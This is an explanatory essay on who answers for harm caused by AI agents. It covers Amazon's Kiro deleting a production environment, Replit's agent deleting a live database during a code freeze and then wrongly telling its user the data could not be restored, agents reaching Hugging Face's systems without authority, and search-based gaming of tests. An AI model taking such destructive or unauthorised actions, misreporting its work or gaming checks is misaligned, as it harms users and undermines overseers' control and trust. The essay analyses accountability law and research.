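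The argument that intelligence doesn't matter holds for these cases, but people's beliefs about a system's intelligence affect how much authority they give it. Narayanan lists a "veneer of accuracy" among the harms of using AI to predict social outcomes, and in Marketplace's *Not all AI is, well, AI* (2025) he objects to using rebranded old statistics for decisions such as who stays in jail before trial. An official might question a two-line formula but defer to the same formula when it is called AI, in which case the label itself does harm.

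### What a more capable system changes

The averaging rule also shows the limits of a weak system, since it could not have searched for a way around a tribunal. It always performs the same division, so somebody could find its faults by hand, as Peter Whiteford effectively did in 2017.

An agent with a command line is much harder to check in advance. If it can choose among 20 commands at each of ten steps, it has about 10 trillion possible sequences. If one in a million of these passes the test without doing the work, there are about 10 million ways to game the task. Designers who examine 1,000 sequences at random have only a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing one, while a search that tries 10 million sequences is almost certain to find one.

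The best reason to care about capability is that more capable systems can find exploits that weaker ones miss. For example, simulated drivers stopped a car on a ramp once their networks were large enough. However, finding exploits depends on the strength of the search, the number of available actions and the access the system has, none of which requires general intelligence. Robert Feldt's evolutionary program found a number overflow that he had not foreseen, though it would score close to zero on any broad measure of intelligence.

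A capable system can also cause harm beyond the authority people grant it. Officials gave Robodebt's software its power over debts, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without being given any authority over them. The permissions given to a system that can do this are a poor guide to the harm it could cause, so designers have to consider what access it could obtain.

More capable systems can also avoid some failures. A language model in the data-entry test can notice that a file is empty and report it, whereas the averaging rule could not detect that a person's wages were irregular. The same ability to examine a situation helps a model both find a loophole and recognise what the user wanted, so a higher intelligence score, on either definition, is not enough to predict whether the model will exploit the loophole or do what the user wanted.

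## Who answers for the harm under each description?

In mid-December 2025, a service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, went down. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to GeekWire's summary, Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". In its public rebuttal, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the interruption affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions.

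The two accounts are compatible. Kiro could delete the environment only because somebody had set up a role with too much access, and that access would have done no harm if nothing had used it. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that Kiro made it. We don't know what the engineers had asked Kiro to do, so we can't tell whether the deletion met a badly worded objective or was just a poor repair.

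Amazon made Kiro, employed the engineers and controlled the permissions, so it was responsible for the interruption under either description. But Amazon also sells AI coding tools, and calling the interruption "user error" shifts blame away from the product. If a customer had given Kiro the same access, that explanation would have left the customer with the loss.

Another deletion, in July 2025, did involve a customer. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent produced an apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part" and told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

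Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not leave the blame with the agent. He wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also treated the incident as a design error and began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

| Label | Who answers for the AWS interruption | Who answers for the Replit deletion | What the label can hide |
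| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI error | Amazon, as Kiro's maker, or nobody if the inquiry stops at the agent | Replit, as the agent's maker, or nobody | Who gave the agent its access |
| User error | The engineers who let Kiro make changes | Lemkin, for trusting the agent with live data | Whether the tool should have allowed the deletion at all |
| Design error | Whoever at Amazon set up the roles and the review process | Replit, for not separating test data from live data | What the agent did, and which instructions it ignored |

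"User error" fits Lemkin's case badly, because *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that he had written key limits in capital letters. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case where the label fits better. A small setup mistake on a new laptop led the coding tool Claude Code to erase the live version of Alexey Grigorev's website, including years of course data. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

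Labels can also change after the fact. Nolan reports that an internal Amazon document about a later series of outages cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting to discuss the outages. Amazon said publicly that only one of those incidents involved AI. It also said that its systems had let a user error have a wider impact than it should have, an explanation that combines a user error with a design error.

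### Bugs, scapegoats and crumple zones

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done with computers. The first is the problem of "many hands". When dozens of people contribute to a system, each can truthfully say that they didn't cause the harm alone. The second is treating bugs as an unavoidable hazard of software. The third is blaming the computer, and the fourth is that companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it.

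Two of these barriers match the two sides of this dispute, since "the AI did it" makes the computer a scapegoat and "it was a bug" treats the harm as inevitable. Nissenbaum called for a standard of care for people who make software and strict liability for defective consumer software, so that its producers would pay for the harm even if nobody could prove carelessness.

Andreas Matthias thought learning machines posed a harder problem. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. A machine that changes its own rules as it learns may leave neither its manufacturer nor its operator with enough control. If it then harms someone, it would be unjust to blame any of the people involved. Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, so he concluded that society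 would have to face this responsibility gap.

The main reply is that people can be responsible for harm without predicting the particular act that causes it. A farmer who lights a bonfire in a dry field can't say where the sparks will land, but he is responsible for his neighbour's burnt barn because anyone could expect such a fire to spread. Similarly, people can answer for their decision to use an unpredictable system, the access they gave it and the checks they left out. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". People only needed to foresee that an unsupervised agent with wide permissions might do something like deleting an environment, not which environment Kiro would delete.

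The reply does not settle which people should answer, and the wrong person may take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the human nearest to the accident may absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

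Uber's safety driver is a partial example, since she was watching her phone but was also working alone in a job that Uber had made harder. The AWS engineers are an uncertain example. They reportedly chose to let Kiro work without human intervention, so they had a good deal of control. But Huang writes that Amazon had set a target for engineers to use its coding tool for at least 80 per cent of their weekly work. If so, managers had a part in that choice, and calling the outcome "user error" leaves them out. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, so it evidently did not think better user behaviour would be enough.

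### What courts and legislators have decided

Air Canada tried the scapegoat defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and lost. Its chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, that he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives including a chatbot". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called that "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, in a passage reproduced in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024).

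Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares. According to Mondaq, the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning in this case is fairly ordinary. On his blog, Barry Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

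The tribunal treated the chatbot as a tool, but Air Canada would not necessarily have done better if the chatbot had been treated as an employee, because employers generally have to pay for the harm their employees do at work. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 per cent took the employer past the state's 60 per cent threshold, above which a defendant may have to pay the other defendants' shares as well. The finding against the employee therefore increased what the employer owed.

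Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, someone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not defend a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, presents the law as a way to ensure accountability as the technology develops. A victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and *California Civil Code section 1714.46* preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability.

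A developer can't tell a California court that its agent acted on its own, but it can still try to show that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the agent did. It is unclear how courts will distinguish the two arguments. The developer can also blame user error, since defendants may offer evidence that other people were at fault, according to a summary of the law by AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

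The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Calling an act the system's own behaviour is therefore no defence, and may help to prove the defect. User error can still reduce the compensation if the user is the injured person.

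The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or the loss of data that people use for their work, so it would not help an entrepreneur who lost a business database or someone who received a false demand to repay a welfare debt.

For claims that depend on fault, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims still have to rely on national rules about fault, and the companies they sue usually hold most of the evidence.

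### Does wording change whom people blame?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the worry that talking about a system's behaviour hides the people responsible, but experiments on wording only weakly support that worry.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent studies, with 815 people in the United States. Some read articles with phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read the same articles with neutral phrases. Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for various harms. When the researchers pooled the results for the two kinds of AI system described, the evidence favoured little or no effect on any of the three rankings. But the articles were about AI in general,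 and the harms came from separate scenarios. A news report that describes one accident in human terms might have more influence on how readers judge that accident.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the company had designed the chatbot, and the advice "was generated by" it. The students rated responsibility on a scale from 1 to 100.

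Petersen and Almor conclude that the first version led people to hold the company less responsible, but the average ratings don't show this. The company scored 72 in the first version and 69 in the second, and the AI scored 50 and 49. The effect appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for the students' experience with AI, and it is barely statistically significant. The ratings were unevenly distributed, which was a reason to use such a model, but the result needs repeating with more people.

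People respond much more strongly to changes in the facts about who decided what. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money. Three groups of 50 to 60 people read different versions and rated blame from 0 to 100. The effect size in the table is the average difference between the two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of that difference.

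| What the participants read | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

The second version is a simple case of a misspecified objective, since the user asked for money and did not rule out theft. Participants blamed the AI more than the user, but still blamed the user a fair amount. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose hacking, participants rated the human's blame at 94 and the AI's at about 25. They therefore blamed a human more than an AI for making the same choice.

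*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) found a similar pattern among 300 people who read a story about a legal decision. As the AI's described role grew from small to large, ratings of human responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 2.0 to 4.8. These are large effects, but the stories also gave the human less authority as the AI's role grew. A person with less control is arguably less responsible, so the readers may have judged correctly.

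People can blame the AI without excusing its developer. In another of their experiments, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests in one version and ignored the results in the other, with about 80 people in each. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both versions. Ratings for the user fell, but those for the AI hardly changed. Participants rated the developer and the AI on separate scales, so they could blame both heavily.

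If a jury divides fault into percentages and assigns some to an AI system, the AI has no money to pay its share. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American mock jurors two of four stories each and asked them to divide the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. In one story, which resembled the Replit case, an AI system deleted business data. About 36 per cent of the jurors put some fault on the AI in at least one story. One juror gave the AI 65 per cent for deleting the data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

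The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had first given the same figures for a story about a leaked manuscript reassigned the AI's 15 per cent in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, later | 10% | 55% | 35% | Not allowed |
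| Second juror, later | 12% | 47% | 41% | Not allowed |
| Third juror, later | 25% | 30% | 45% | Not allowed |

Only the first juror gave the AI's whole share to the company. If the victim lost $100,000 and the law simply deducts the victim's own share of the fault, the victim would recover $90,000 under the first juror's figures and $75,000 under the third's. In the few American states where any fault by the victim can bar a claim, the victim could get nothing under either set of figures.

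In 71 of the 97 cases where a juror had blamed the AI (73 per cent), some of that blame moved to the victim, the user or both, instead of going to the company. Some increase is unavoidable if jurors just scale up the other shares, as the second juror did. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 cases (27 per cent). These are judgements by paid online volunteers about short stories, and real jurors would hear lawyers argue over the evidence. The result still supports part of Elish's concern, that blame first placed on a machine can move to people near it.

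Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow remedy. If a company or user deployed AI without reasonable care, a victim could recover full compensation from either of them, however the jury had divided the fault between them. Courts could also treat the AI's share of the fault as the company's, as the Pennsylvania court did with the employee's share. Both remedies still allow people to say that the AI system did something.

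### Where a gap remains

Saying that Kiro deleted an environment, or that Replit's agent ignored a code freeze, describes what happened without excusing the people who built the system, chose its permissions or profited from it. The Canadian tribunal and the Californian and European legislators have not treated such descriptions as an excuse. In most of the cases so far, somebody had neglected an ordinary precaution, so there are people who can fairly answer for the harm.

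Responsibility is difficult to assign when the developer, the company and the user of an AI agent all took reasonable care. Suppose the company tests the agent thoroughly, restricts its access and monitors its work, but the agent finds a weakness that no expert knew about and damages another firm's systems. A negligence claim would probably fail. Nguyen and colleagues note that no American state has enacted strict liability for AI products, so the damaged firm might have to bear its own loss. The European directive wouldn't help the firm either, because it compensates only individuals.

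Strict liability could close the gap in compensation by making the company pay without proof that it did anything wrong. It would not make anyone blameworthy, so Matthias's gap remains in that limited sense, though people already live with something similar when a carefully made machine fails for a reason nobody could have known.

A more practical gap in responsibility arises when people approve an agent's work one step at a time. Huang points out that a user may approve 47 operations, each reasonable, without authorising the result. The user can say that no single step looked dangerous, and the developer can say that the user approved every one. This is the problem of many hands again, except that software now takes most of the steps. A record of who gave the agent its task, access and limits would at least show who made the decisions that mattered.

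Each incident that a company discloses also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In early 2025, a developer might have persuaded a court that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to break into an unrelated company. Since the attack on Hugging Face, developers of similar agents cannot easily claim that.
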